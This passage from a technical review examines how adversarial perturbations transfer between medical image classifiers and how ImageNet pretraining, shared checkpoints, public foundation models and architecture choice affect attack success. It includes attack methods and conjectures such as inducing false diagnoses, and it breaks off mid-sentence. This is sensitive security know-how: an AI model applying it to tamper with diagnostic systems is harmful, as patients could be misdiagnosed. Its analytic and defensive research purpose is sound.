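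These formulas hold only where the loss is close to linear. The gradients shift over larger changes, so PGD recalculates them at each of its 20 steps.

### A toy case

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not come from real networks. Suppose that each network's gradient is the sum of a shared part, which is the same in both, and a private part of length 1. The shared part and the two private parts are all at right angles to one another. If the shared part has length s, the product of the two gradients is s² and each gradient has length √(s² + 1), so

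$$\cos\varphi = \frac{s^2}{s^2+1}$$

Suppose also that both networks give the image a raw score 1 unit away from the threshold, and that these are the gradients of that score. The last two columns show how far the attacker must move along the surrogate's gradient to change each network's prediction.

| Length of the shared part | Cosine | Distance to the surrogate's threshold | Distance to the target's threshold |
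|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 4.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Never reached |

If the shared part has length 2, an attacker can fool the target with a change 25% larger than the one needed to fool the surrogate, but if it has length 0.5, the change must be five times as large as the surrogate's and might no longer be subtle.

Under both of Bortsova and colleagues' explanations, two pretrained networks have a longer shared part than two randomly initialized ones. The latter would still have a shared part, because they learn similar things from the same medical images, and attacks between them also transferred.

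### Alignment and gradient length in experiments

Demontis and colleagues tested their measure on handwritten digits and Android malware. In the digit test, they trained several kinds of model, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks, to tell 8s from 9s. Each target was trained on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others. When the gradients of surrogate and target were better aligned, the transferred perturbation was closer to the one a white-box attacker would have used, and the target's error rate was closer to its white-box level. The malware results were similar. These results support the formula, but they do not show that ImageNet weights align the gradients of medical classifiers, because the study did not examine pretraining and its digit networks had only two hidden layers of 50 units.

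The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, which pretraining may affect too. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuned networks tended to have shorter gradients than networks trained from scratch. They pretrained a network on digits with colored backgrounds, fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, and attacked it with white-box FGSM at ε = 0.125 on the −1 to 1 scale. The fine-tuned network classified 84.96% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 50.86% for a network trained from scratch.

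If medical classifiers behave the same way, this could explain an apparent contradiction in Bortsova and colleagues' results. When target and surrogate shared an architecture, pretrained targets held up better than randomly initialized ones against randomly initialized surrogates, but on retinal photographs and chest X-rays they did much worse against pretrained surrogates. A shorter gradient would protect pretrained targets from poorly aligned surrogates, but a pretrained surrogate would be aligned closely enough to outweigh that protection. This explanation is a conjecture, because Bortsova and colleagues did not report gradient lengths or angles.

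### Nearby decision boundaries

Bortsova and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of decision boundaries, which separate the images a network labels healthy from those it labels diseased. They cite *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), in which Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues started from a correctly classified input, moved towards an adversarial example made on one model, and measured the distance to that model's boundary and to another model's. For neural networks trained on handwritten digits, the first model's boundary was an average distance of 1.64 away, and the gap between the two boundaries averaged only 0.32. The attack's perturbations had a length of 5, well past both boundaries.

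For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were also closer to each other than to the data when measured in random directions and towards the nearest image from another class. But boundaries are not always this close. Tramèr and colleagues built a modified digit dataset on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models.

High accuracy can also bring two classifiers' boundaries close together, and *TRS* (2021) shows theoretically that this happens in the regions where most of the data lie. However, pretrained networks seem to share something beyond their accuracy. The pretrained retinal networks were more accurate on unaltered images than the randomly initialized ones. If this alone explained their stronger transfer, attacks between one pretrained and one randomly initialized network should have worked better than attacks between two randomly initialized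 ones. They worked worse on retinal photographs, and also on chest X-rays when the two networks had the same architecture. The chest X-ray results were mixed when the architectures differed.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct medical evidence about what the networks share. The study used retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and compared networks by canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely the outputs of a layer in one network match those of the corresponding layer in another when both receive the same images. The table gives similarity scores for two ResNet-50 networks after medical training.

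| Part of the network, from input to output | Same ImageNet weights | Different random weights |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Block 1 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Block 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Block 3 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Block 4 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Pretrained networks remained more alike, mostly in the early layers. Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layers of large networks changed little during medical training even when the networks started from random weights, probably because they had far more weights than the task needed. A network about a tenth the size of ResNet-50 changed more and lost some of the edge-detecting filters it had learned from ImageNet. Attacks might therefore transfer less well between small pretrained networks, but Bortsova and colleagues did not test any that small.

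Raghu and colleagues also found that, in the upper layers of large architectures, two networks that started from different random weights resembled each other more than either resembled a pretrained one. This may be why randomly initialized surrogates worked better than pretrained ones against randomly initialized targets, even though surrogate and target shared no starting weights.

However, similar layers do not guarantee aligned gradients. The pretrained networks in the table also shared both their starting weights and their ImageNet features, and later work separately supports each as an explanation for transfer.

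*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), whose tasks include chest X-rays, found no "performance barrier" between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. This means that one network's weights can be changed gradually into the other's without performance becoming poor along the way. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) cites this result as a reason such networks have similar properties. The comparison works only for networks of the same architecture, so it cannot explain transfer between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121.

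*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound for networks in which the developer freezes the pretrained layers and trains only a new final layer. The average increase in loss under attack is at most a constant times the average distance the worst perturbation moves the pretrained features. The constant depends on the type of loss and the weights of the final layer. If a surrogate and a target use identical frozen features, any perturbation moves those features equally in both, but each model's final layer determines how much its score changes.

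The theorem sets an upper limit on the scaled increase in loss, so it does not guarantee that an attack will transfer. With ImageNet features and a set of small everyday images, the increase was 1.11, far below the limit of 15.7. Bortsova and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, which changes the features, so the theorem does not apply directly to their classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues directly tested the effect of a shared pretrained starting point, though only on non-medical images. In one test, they trained the surrogate and the target on two different collections of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.125, the target correctly classified 70.59% of the attacked images when both models had started from the same network, pretrained on digits with colored backgrounds, compared with more than 80% when both had started from scratch.

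In another test, the shared start did not help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues pretrained on plain handwritten digits and then trained both networks on digits with colored backgrounds. The transfer attack, measured relative to a white-box attack, was weaker between these networks than between networks trained from scratch. They suspect that the pretraining images were too different from the later ones. If so, identical starting weights help the attacker only when the pretrained features also suit the new task. The pathology result may be a medical example of this, but one exception in a digit experiment is weak evidence.

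### Does transfer grow with the accuracy gained from pretraining?

Bortsova and colleagues see the link between accuracy gains from pretraining and stronger transfer as further evidence that networks retain ImageNet features. They reason that a network whose accuracy improves more has kept more of what it learned from ImageNet.

The table compares their main experiment with their test on small training sets, in which the targets were trained on a tenth as many images and the surrogates on images from other patients. "Extra damage" is the AUC under attack when both networks were randomly initialized minus the AUC when both were pretrained, for networks of the same architecture. A positive number means attacks between pretrained networks were stronger.

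| | Clean AUC gained, main test | Extra damage, main test | Clean AUC gained, small sets | Extra damage, small sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pathology | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

In the main test, the correlation between the two quantities is 0.97, but it is based on three data points. Under the usual statistical assumptions, three unrelated pairs of numbers would have a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 15% of the time. Three datasets would also fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

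The results from small training sets weaken the case further. On pathology images, the extra damage turned slightly positive even though pretraining lowered the clean AUC from 0.81 to 0.79. On chest X-rays, the gain in accuracy grew while the extra damage shrank. The two tests also differed in the surrogates' training data, so these shifts do not disprove the claim. The retinal results from small training sets are hard to interpret because the randomly initialized classifier had a clean AUC of only 0.61, which left little for an attack to damage.

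The accuracy gained from pretraining is also a poor measure of how much a network retains from ImageNet. When Raghu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on about 250,000 retinal photographs, pretraining raised its AUC only from 0.964 to 0.967. With 5,000 photographs, pretraining raised it from 0.922 to 0.946. Bortsova and colleagues' randomly initialized networks reached an AUC of only 0.61 on a similar task with about 3,900 images. Differences in image quality, labels or training methods could explain the gap between the two studies' randomly initialized networks, and none of these indicates how many ImageNet features survive. In Raghu and colleagues' experiments, pretrained networks differed internally from randomly initialized ones even when their accuracy was nearly equal.

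Color is another difference between the datasets. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) reports that ImageNet features fit grayscale medical images poorly, which might explain why chest X-rays benefited less than retinal photographs. This does not explain why the pathology images, which are in color, did not benefit at all.

### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

Researchers could separate the effect of shared weights from that of retained features by training the same architecture on ImageNet twice, from different random weights. A target fine-tuned from one checkpoint and a surrogate fine-tuned from the other would have the same architecture and similar ImageNet features, but different starting weights. Raghu and colleagues mention the option of repeating the ImageNet training for every run, but they used one fixed set of weights because that is what developers normally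 do.

A complete test would use four kinds of pair, all with the same architecture, medical images and attack:

| | Same starting weights | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet features** | One shared checkpoint (retinal AUC 0.00) | Two separately trained checkpoints (not tested) |
| **No ImageNet features** | The same random weights in both (not tested) | Different random weights (retinal AUC 0.44) |

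The figures are from Bortsova and colleagues. If two networks started from separate ImageNet checkpoints also gave an AUC near 0, retained features would be enough to explain the retinal result. An AUC near 0.44 would suggest that the result depends on shared starting weights. Starting both networks from the same random weights would show what a common starting point contributes without ImageNet features.

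Pretrained weights also differ from random weights in their typical size, and Raghu and colleagues found that this difference alone speeds up training. The researchers could randomly shuffle the pretrained weights within each layer and start both networks from the same shuffled weights, which would preserve the sizes but destroy the features. They should also use a perturbation budget smaller than 0.02 on retinal photographs, because an AUC of 0.00 cannot fall any further under a stronger attack. Training several networks of each kind would average out chance differences.

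A first step would need no new training, because Bortsova and colleagues released their networks. Anyone could calculate the angles between the networks' gradients on the test images. If the gradients of pretrained retinal networks were no better aligned than those of randomly initialized ones, that would count against both explanations.

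## Attacks built from the public ImageNet model or from natural images alone

In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, every surrogate had learned its task from medical images. An attacker without such images might still know which public checkpoint the target started from, and could mount a transfer attack by using that checkpoint as the surrogate. Another attacker might have the target's weights, for example because the developer published them, but only everyday photographs, and could mount a white-box attack with these unsuitable images. Researchers have tested attacks from a public checkpoint almost entirely on non-medical targets, and the main medical results come from attacks that used the target's weights.

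### How a change in the public model's features reaches a fine-tuned model

The simplest attack is to alter an image until the ImageNet model classifies it as a different object, in the hope that the medical classifier will also misclassify it. *Smart App Attack* (2022) reports poor results for this approach against flower classifiers built on three public networks. Images crafted from the public network's decision boundaries usually failed to fool the flower classifiers because the two tasks differed too much. The study's own attack had a success rate at least 133% higher.

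More successful attacks ignore the labels and change the features, which are the numbers that the network's inner layers compute from the image. If h(x) stands for the public model's features for image x, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(x)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every pixel } i$$

where D measures how far apart two sets of features are. Solving this requires no medical labels and no knowledge of the diagnosis. Like any transfer attack, it works better the more closely the two networks' gradients align.

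If the developer froze the pretrained layers, as in Nern and colleagues' theorem, a perturbation changes the target's features exactly as it changes the public model's. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) assumes that, for fine-tuned networks in general, each output is roughly a weighted sum of the pretrained network's outputs. If so, a perturbation that greatly changes the pretrained network's outputs would probably change the fine-tuned network's outputs too.

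However, the attacker does not know the weights in that sum. Suppose a healthy X-ray has two features, with values 1 and 2, and the attack changes them to 4 and 1. One hospital's classifier multiplies the features by 1 and −2 in its final layer, and a positive total means disease. Its score rises from −3 to 2, so the attack succeeds. Another hospital's classifier multiplies them by −1 and −1, so its score falls from −3 to −5 and it becomes more confident that the patient is healthy. The same problem arises with thousands of features.

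Fine-tuning the whole network adds uncertainty because it also changes the features. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, observed that an image pushed just outside its class in the public model may be classified correctly again after fine-tuning, so they try to push the image as far as the perturbation budget allows. Attackers can also concentrate on the early layers, which Raghu and colleagues found to be the most similar across medical networks fine-tuned from the same weights.

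### When the attacker has the model from which the target was fine-tuned

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a target's own starting model works as a surrogate. They trained a network on 60,000 handwritten digits, fine-tuned it on 74 digits from another collection, and attacked the fine-tuned network with adversarial images computed on the original network with FGSM. The perturbation budget was about 16 gray levels on the 0–255 scale, the same as in their tests described earlier.

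The fine-tuned network classified all of the images correctly before the attack, but only 17.53% of them afterward. When the two networks shared only an earlier starting point, the figure was 70.59%. The transferred images lowered accuracy more than FGSM images computed on the target itself, which is possible because a single FGSM step is a fairly weak white-box attack.

This case favors the attacker because fine-tuning on 74 images probably left the weights close to where they started, and both networks sorted images into the same ten digits. Zhang and colleagues note that an ImageNet model cannot be used in this way against a network with different labels. They also found that the attack transferred better when the original training images resembled the target's. They tested digits and small everyday photographs but no medical images. The closest medical parallel would be a hospital that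 fine-tunes a published chest X-ray classifier on a few of its own images.

### Attacks that need no knowledge of the task

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*, removed the need for matching labels. Their attacker downloads a public model and computes one fixed pattern that raises the outputs of the model's early layers as much as possible. The method adds random noise during this computation to help the pattern transfer. They report a large improvement over earlier methods when attacking public models fine-tuned for ten downstream tasks, none of them medical.

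Zhou and colleagues instead trained a second network, called a generator, to produce the fixed pattern. The generator learns to move the features away from their original values and alter fine texture in the image. The attacker needs the public model and some unrelated photographs. They tested the attack on models trained by 14 self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Their budget was 10 gray levels on the 0–255 scale, about four times the budget in Bortsova and colleagues' main experiments.

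For models pretrained on ImageNet, the attack changed the downstream classifier's prediction 66.88% to 83.02% of the time on average, depending on the pretraining method. It still worked well after the researchers fine-tuned all the layers of one type of model. The four downstream datasets contained everyday objects and traffic signs, with no medical images.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a small patch in the corner of the image, which raised the averages to between 91.39% and 94.67%. However, a doctor could notice the patch.

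*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) computes a separate perturbation for each image. It attacks vision transformers, which represent an image as a list of tokens, each a set of numbers that mostly describes one patch of the image. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the original and altered tokens, so that the altered tokens point in a different direction from the originals.

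The method attacks the first layer and stops if the average similarity falls below 0.25. Otherwise, it attacks the middle and late layers together, selects the four layers whose tokens changed most, and attacks those again.

Zheng and colleagues used the same budget as Zhou and colleagues and the same ten downstream datasets as Ban and Dong. The table shows the average share of test images that fully fine-tuned networks misclassified. The rows are three ways of pretraining on ImageNet: AugReg trains a network on labeled images, MAE trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image, and DINO trains it to give similar features to different views of the same image.

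| Pretraining method | Ban and Dong's fixed pattern | Zheng and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 34.39% | 96.44% |
| MAE | 94.74% | 94.77% |
| DINO | 23.02% | 88.13% |
| Average | 50.72% | 93.11% |

The fixed pattern worked well only on MAE models. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the early layers matter more in those models because the models learn to reconstruct images. An attacker who knows only that a target started from an ImageNet model may therefore need to find out how the developer pretrained it, or use a method that works for several kinds of pretraining.

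Zheng and colleagues' own attack was weakest on photographs of house numbers for all three pretraining methods. Its success rate there fell to 37.09% for the DINO model. House numbers look less like typical ImageNet photographs than most of the other test images do, and X-rays look even less like them. This suggests the attack would succeed less often on medical images, although one dataset is weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues also tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best results. An attacker who could not test images on the target would have to guess those settings.

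The target may not need to share the attacker's version of the public model. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, used public versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to attack more than 20 systems built on CLIP. With each pixel value changed by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, the attack also worked on systems whose image network had a different architecture from the attacker's. The systems outlined objects, detected them, wrote captions or answered questions about pictures, but none had a medical task.

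### Choosing the wrong answer in advance

A large change in an image's features is not enough to produce a particular diagnosis. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, by Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), the attacker chooses a "threat image" that shows the desired answer. A generator then perturbs each image differently so that its features nearly match those of the threat image.

If the target uses the public model's layers unchanged, an attacker who matches another image's features does not need to know the final layer, because two images with identical features get identical scores whatever its weights. In principle, one X-ray with an obvious pneumothorax could serve as the threat image for a clinic that wants false positives. Lei and colleagues did not test this. Their targets classified everyday objects and animals, and the models in their main experiments were pretrained on CIFAR-10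 rather than ImageNet.

An attack counts as successful when the target gives the altered image the same label as the threat image. With frozen layers, the average success rate over ten pretraining methods ranged from 60.83% to 100%, depending on the attacker's images and the downstream task. With the whole network fine-tuned, five of six models had average success rates above 99%, and the sixth had 84.26%. The fine-tuning test left out the W-MSE and MoCo v3 models, which had been the hardest to attack on the same downstream task with frozen layers.

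Attacks succeeded less consistently when the attacker had the wrong public model. A generator trained on a SimCLR model had success rates between 19.59% and 99.87% against models with the same architecture that were pretrained with eight other methods.

### Why rates above 90% would not carry over to a yes-or-no diagnosis

The number of classes affects these success rates. Suppose an attack disrupts the features so badly that the target model gives every image the same label. If the test set has equal numbers of images in each of k classes, the model mislabels a fraction 1 − 1/k of the images, which is 99% for 100 classes, 90% for ten and 50% for two.

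Many of the published figures are close to these values. Against fully fine-tuned models, Zheng and colleagues' attack caused errors on about 99% of images in a 100-class task for all three pretraining methods. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 task, the error rates for the three methods were 91.94%, 89.92% and 74.82%. In Lei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy fell to 10.21% whenever the classifier gave every image the chosen label.

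The same disruption of a pneumonia classifier might therefore cause errors on only half of a balanced test set, all in one group of patients. It could still be dangerous, because a classifier that called every X-ray healthy would miss every case of pneumonia.

### The nearest medical test

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) applies the public-checkpoint attack to medical images. Pathology foundation models are large networks, pretrained on microscope images, that developers can adapt to many diagnostic tasks. The researchers computed one fixed pattern on a single model, UNI2-h, and trained simple classifiers on the features of seven foundation models. The pattern substantially lowered the classifiers' accuracy on test images used neither to make the pattern nor to train the classifiers.

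An attacker can therefore use a public model to harm medical classifiers without access to the classifiers' final layers. But the public model in this test was pretrained on pathology images, which match the diagnostic task far better than ImageNet photographs do, and the developers left the pretrained layers unchanged. No published study appears to have used only an ImageNet checkpoint to attack fine-tuned medical classifiers without access to their weights.

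### Universal perturbations made from everyday photographs

Minagi and colleagues studied an attacker who has the medical classifier's weights but no medical images. They reasoned that a network fine-tuned from ImageNet weights stays close to the original model and may therefore respond similarly to everyday photographs and medical images. If so, a pattern that changes the network's output for photographs could also do so for medical images.

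The method starts with a blank pattern and goes through 100,000 photographs once, in random order. The medical classifier gives each photograph a medical label, even though the label makes no sense. The method computes FGSM steps that would change these labels, adds them to the pattern and keeps the pattern below a size limit.

Minagi and colleagues set the size limit as a percentage of an average image's norm. For skin lesions and chest X-rays, the norm is the overall length used earlier in the gradient formulas, so the 4% limit applies to the whole pattern rather than to each pixel. If a typical gray level were 150 on the 0–255 scale, a 4% pattern would typically change a pixel by about 6 levels. For OCT scans, the 8% limit applies to each pixel and allows a change of at most about 20 gray levels on the same scale. The researchers describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable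 from the originals.

At 4%, patterns made from ImageNet photographs fooled ResNet50 on about 70% of skin lesions, VGG16 on 30% to 50%, and Inception-v3 on about 80%. On chest X-rays, the rate was about 50% for all three architectures. On OCT scans at 8%, ResNet50 and VGG16 were slightly easier to fool than Inception-v3, with rates of 60% to 70%. Photographs from Open Images, another public collection, gave broadly similar results, so the attacker does not need the photographs used for pretraining. Patterns made from the medical training images were more effective.

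The wrong answers were concentrated in a few classes. The pretrained Inception-v3 network labeled most altered skin images as melanoma, which in practice could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

### Why the chest X-ray rate levels off near 50%

The X-ray classifier labeled each image as pneumonia or normal, and the test set contained equal numbers of each. The classifier labeled about 80% of the everyday photographs as pneumonia. Because the method is designed to change as many labels as possible, it learned a pattern that pushes images from pneumonia towards normal.

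When the researchers added this pattern to the 540 test X-rays, the network labeled most of them normal. The 270 or so pneumonia images changed their label, but the 270 normal ones already had it, so the fooling rate could not rise much above 50% even if the attack concealed every case of pneumonia. A pattern made from the medical training images, where the classes were balanced, fooled the network on almost all the X-rays.

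The imbalance also weakened attacks in the other direction. Minagi and colleagues designed patterns to produce one chosen label and measured the share of all test images that received it, including those that had it before the attack. The table shows the results for patterns made from ImageNet photographs, with those for a random pattern of the same size in parentheses.

| Chosen label | Inception-v3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
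|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (skin) | 97.1% (14.5%) | 96.0% (11.8%) | 10.5% (8.8%) |
| Abnormal blood vessel growth (OCT) | 99.2% (26.5%) | 35.5% (26.1%) | 98.3% (25.4%) |
| Pneumonia (chest X-ray) | 60.0% (45.0%) | 75.3% (46.1%) | 72.3% (44.1%) |

For pneumonia, most photographs already had the chosen label, so the method rarely needed to change the pattern. If all the true pneumonia cases kept their label, a success rate of 60.0% means only about a fifth of healthy patients received a false diagnosis. A clinic seeking false positives would therefore succeed with far fewer than 60% of its healthy patients.

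The results for melanoma and abnormal blood vessels show that an attack's success can depend heavily on the network's architecture. The melanoma attack almost always worked on two networks but had almost no effect on VGG16. The article's text attributes this failure to ResNet50, but its results table shows it was VGG16.

### What changed with random initialization

Minagi and colleagues trained their randomly initialized Inception-v3 networks for six times as many epochs as the pretrained ones and retuned the attack's step size. All the fooling rates in the table are for the randomly initialized networks at the doubled pattern sizes.

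| | Skin lesions | OCT scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ImageNet initialization | 87.7% | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| Clean accuracy, random initialization | 79.2% | 95.3% | 97.8% |
| Pattern size | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| Fooling rate, pattern from ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
| Fooling rate, pattern from medical training images | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| Fooling rate, random pattern | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

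The skin-lesion results fit the researchers' explanation best. The randomly initialized network was still easy to fool with a pattern made from skin images, but patterns made from everyday photographs fooled it much less often than they fooled the pretrained network. Its lower accuracy on clean images complicates the comparison, because the fooling rate counts every changed label, including changes from a wrong diagnosis to the right one. The rate therefore does not measure how many additional patients would be misdiagnosed.

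On chest X-rays, the randomly initialized network was harder to fool with either kind of pattern. The pattern made from medical images fooled the pretrained network on almost every X-ray, but it fooled the randomly initialized network on only 45.9%, even at twice the size. The drop from about 50% to 22.2% for the pattern made from everyday photographs may therefore have little to do with ImageNet features.

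The OCT results go against the explanation, because everyday photographs worked as well as OCT scans against a network that had never been trained on photographs. The pattern was large, up to about 41 gray levels on the 0–255 scale, but a random pattern of the same size changed only 9.9% of labels. ImageNet weights are evidently not necessary for this attack, at least when the attacker can use a pattern that large. The experiment used one randomly initialized network per dataset, so it is hard to know how well these differences would hold up if it were repeated.

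### Why this is not a full black-box attack

Every FGSM step in Minagi and colleagues' method uses the target model's gradient, which requires access to its weights. The study therefore shows only that an attacker who has the target model can attack it without medical images. Minagi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that attackers may often have the weights, because some developers release medical models as open source and hospitals may share trained models to avoid sharing patient data.

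Everyday photographs help only some attackers. Someone who has both the classifier's weights and the image they want to alter can compute a white-box perturbation for that image directly, without any other images. A pattern made from photographs is more useful to an attacker who has to prepare it before seeing any patient's image, for example to add it automatically to every scan that a hospital sends to its classifier.

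Minagi and colleagues also suggest that an attacker without the target's weights might estimate them from the public model, but they did not try it. A simple test would be to compute a pattern on the ImageNet checkpoint, using photographs and one of the feature-based methods, and add it to the same skin, OCT and X-ray images. The attacker would then prepare the attack without the target's weights or any medical images.

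## What knowing the network architecture adds

An attacker who has the target's training images may still not know its architecture. To test this case, Bortsova and colleagues trained all the networks on the same images, then attacked Inception-v3 targets with DenseNet-121 surrogates and vice versa. The table gives the target's average AUC at ε = 0.02 on the −1 to 1 scale. In each cell, the first number is for a surrogate with the target's architecture and the second is for a surrogate with the other architecture.

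| Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.75 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.48 → 0.64 | 0.41 → 0.71 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63 → 0.71 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.69 |

The increases of 0.11, 0.16 and 0.30 in the second row measure the effect of architecture alone, because two randomly initialized networks share no starting weights even when their architectures match. Pretrained networks with different architectures also start from different checkpoints, so the increases of 0.24, 0.19 and 0.14 in the first row reflect both disadvantages for the attacker.

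On retinal photographs, a surrogate with the wrong architecture still did about three quarters as much damage as one with the right architecture, both between pretrained networks and between randomly initialized ones. On chest X-rays, it did about 60% as much between pretrained networks and 40% as much between randomly initialized ones. On pathology images, the figures were about 45% and 35%. With the wrong architecture, the retinal classifier's AUC was 0.24, so its ranking was still mostly reversed, whereas the pathology classifiers kept an AUC of 0.71 to 0.75.

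### When the starting weights do not match

When only one of the two networks was pretrained, using the wrong architecture raised the AUC by just 0.02 to 0.09. These averages combine opposite results for the two kinds of target. The supplement by Bortsova and colleagues allows 12 comparisons for each kind of target, across three datasets, two combinations of starting weights and two attacks.

The Inception-v3 surrogate produced stronger attacks than the DenseNet-121 surrogate in all 12 comparisons against Inception-v3 targets, lowering the AUC by an average of 0.15 more. It was also stronger in 10 of the 12 comparisons against DenseNet-121 targets, and the DenseNet-121 surrogate led by only 0.01 in the other two. For DenseNet-121 targets, matching the architecture but not the starting weights gave the attacker no advantage.

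When the starting weights matched, the surrogate with the target's architecture was stronger in all 24 comparisons. An attacker who knows the target is a DenseNet-121, but not how it was initialized, should therefore still copy the architecture. Averaged over the two attacks, copying it lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.33 when the starting weights matched and raised it by at most 0.07 when they did not.

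### Neither network is consistently the safer target

Transfer between two architectures can work better in one direction than the other. The table shows the target's AUC in each direction, with FGSM first and PGD second.

| Images and starting weights of both networks | Inception-v3 attacks DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 attacks Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, ImageNet | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
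| Retina, random | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.52 / 0.61 |
| X-ray, ImageNet | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.51 |
| X-ray, random | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Pathology, ImageNet | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| Pathology, random | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.75 |

DenseNet-121 was more vulnerable than Inception-v3 on retinal photographs and pathology images, but less vulnerable on chest X-rays. The small difference between the randomly initialized retinal networks disappears when AUC under attack is measured as a share of clean AUC, because both networks kept 59% under FGSM and 69% under PGD. On pathology images, this adjustment widens the gap, because DenseNet-121 started with a higher AUC and ended with a lower one.

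Bortsova and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to call either architecture innately more robust. Neither is clearly the better surrogate for an attacker who knows that the target is pretrained and thinks the two architectures equally likely. The expected AUC is 0.09 with an Inception-v3 surrogate and 0.15 with a DenseNet-121 surrogate on retinal photographs, 0.42 and 0.39 on chest X-rays, and 0.70 and 0.66 on pathology images.

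### Transfer within and between families of networks

Two architectures are too few to show whether an approximate guess, such as the right family but the wrong depth, is good enough for the attacker. The classic study of that question, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), used everyday photographs. It compared 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, which gave 306 ordered pairs of surrogate and target. The adversarial examples came from 1,000 ImageNet validation images, excluding those that the network already misclassified.

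With an iterative version of FGSM, untargeted attacks between networks of different depths in the same family (DenseNet, ResNet or VGG) succeeded almost 100% of the time. Attacks on other families often did much worse. Networks of different depths cannot load the same checkpoint, so a common design and common training images were enough for near-perfect transfer within these families. But the perturbation budget was 0.3, apparently on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. That would be about 77 gray levels out of 255, or 30 times the budget in Bortsova and colleagues' main experiments.

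Transfer was also asymmetric. Images crafted on VGG-16 usually fooled Inception-v2, but those crafted on Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG. The two VGG networks were the best surrogates for every attack method. Su and colleagues suggest this is because the later networks built on VGG's simple convolutional design.

These rankings hold only partly for medical classifiers. In the ImageNet study, DenseNet-121 resisted attacks from Inception-v3 better than Inception-v3 resisted attacks from DenseNet-121. Bortsova and colleagues found the same pattern on chest X-rays but the reverse on the other two datasets. They also found that attacks transferred well between DenseNet-121 networks only on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and only when both networks were pretrained.

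An attacker who does not know the architecture may not know the target's input size either. Su and colleagues found that resizing adversarial images can make them much less likely to transfer, so they cropped the images or added a white border instead. Bortsova and colleagues used the same image size for both architectures within each dataset, so their attacker did not face this problem.

Su and colleagues point out that an attacker could identify a hidden model's architecture by sending the model adversarial images crafted on each architecture family and seeing which ones fool it. A pure transfer attack does not allow such queries.

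### A large medical comparison without medical training

Curl and colleagues ran the largest of the recent medical comparisons, with seven attacks, five perturbation budgets and four datasets: CheXpert (chest X-rays), DermaMNIST (skin lesions), PathMNIST (tissue samples) and RetinaMNIST (retinal images). They tested attacks among four convolutional networks and among three transformers. Of the 3,500 configurations, 980 attack the surrogate itself, which leaves 2,520 transfer tests. None of these tests pairs a convolutional network with a transformer, so the study cannot show what happens when an attacker guesses the wrong type of network.

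The average black-box success rate between convolutional networks ranged from 52.8% on CheXpert to 95.4% on DermaMNIST. The rate between transformers averaged more than 91% for every pair. Curl and colleagues conclude that an attacker with any one transformer could reliably attack others.

These networks, however, had no medical training, and the success rate includes images that they would have mislabeled even without an attack. Curl and colleagues do not explain how they converted the outputs of networks trained on everyday objects into diagnoses.

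A network that guesses among equally common classes is wrong 80% of the time with five classes, as in RetinaMNIST, and 89% of the time with the nine in PathMNIST. The error rate can be higher when some classes are more common than others. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 514 of the 10,015 training images in HAM10000, the skin-lesion collection behind DermaMNIST, show basal cell carcinoma. A network that gave all 10,015 images this diagnosis would be wrong on 94.9% of them, which would be a 94.9% success rate by Curl and colleagues' definition, even without an attack.

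Several of the results look like error rates of this kind:

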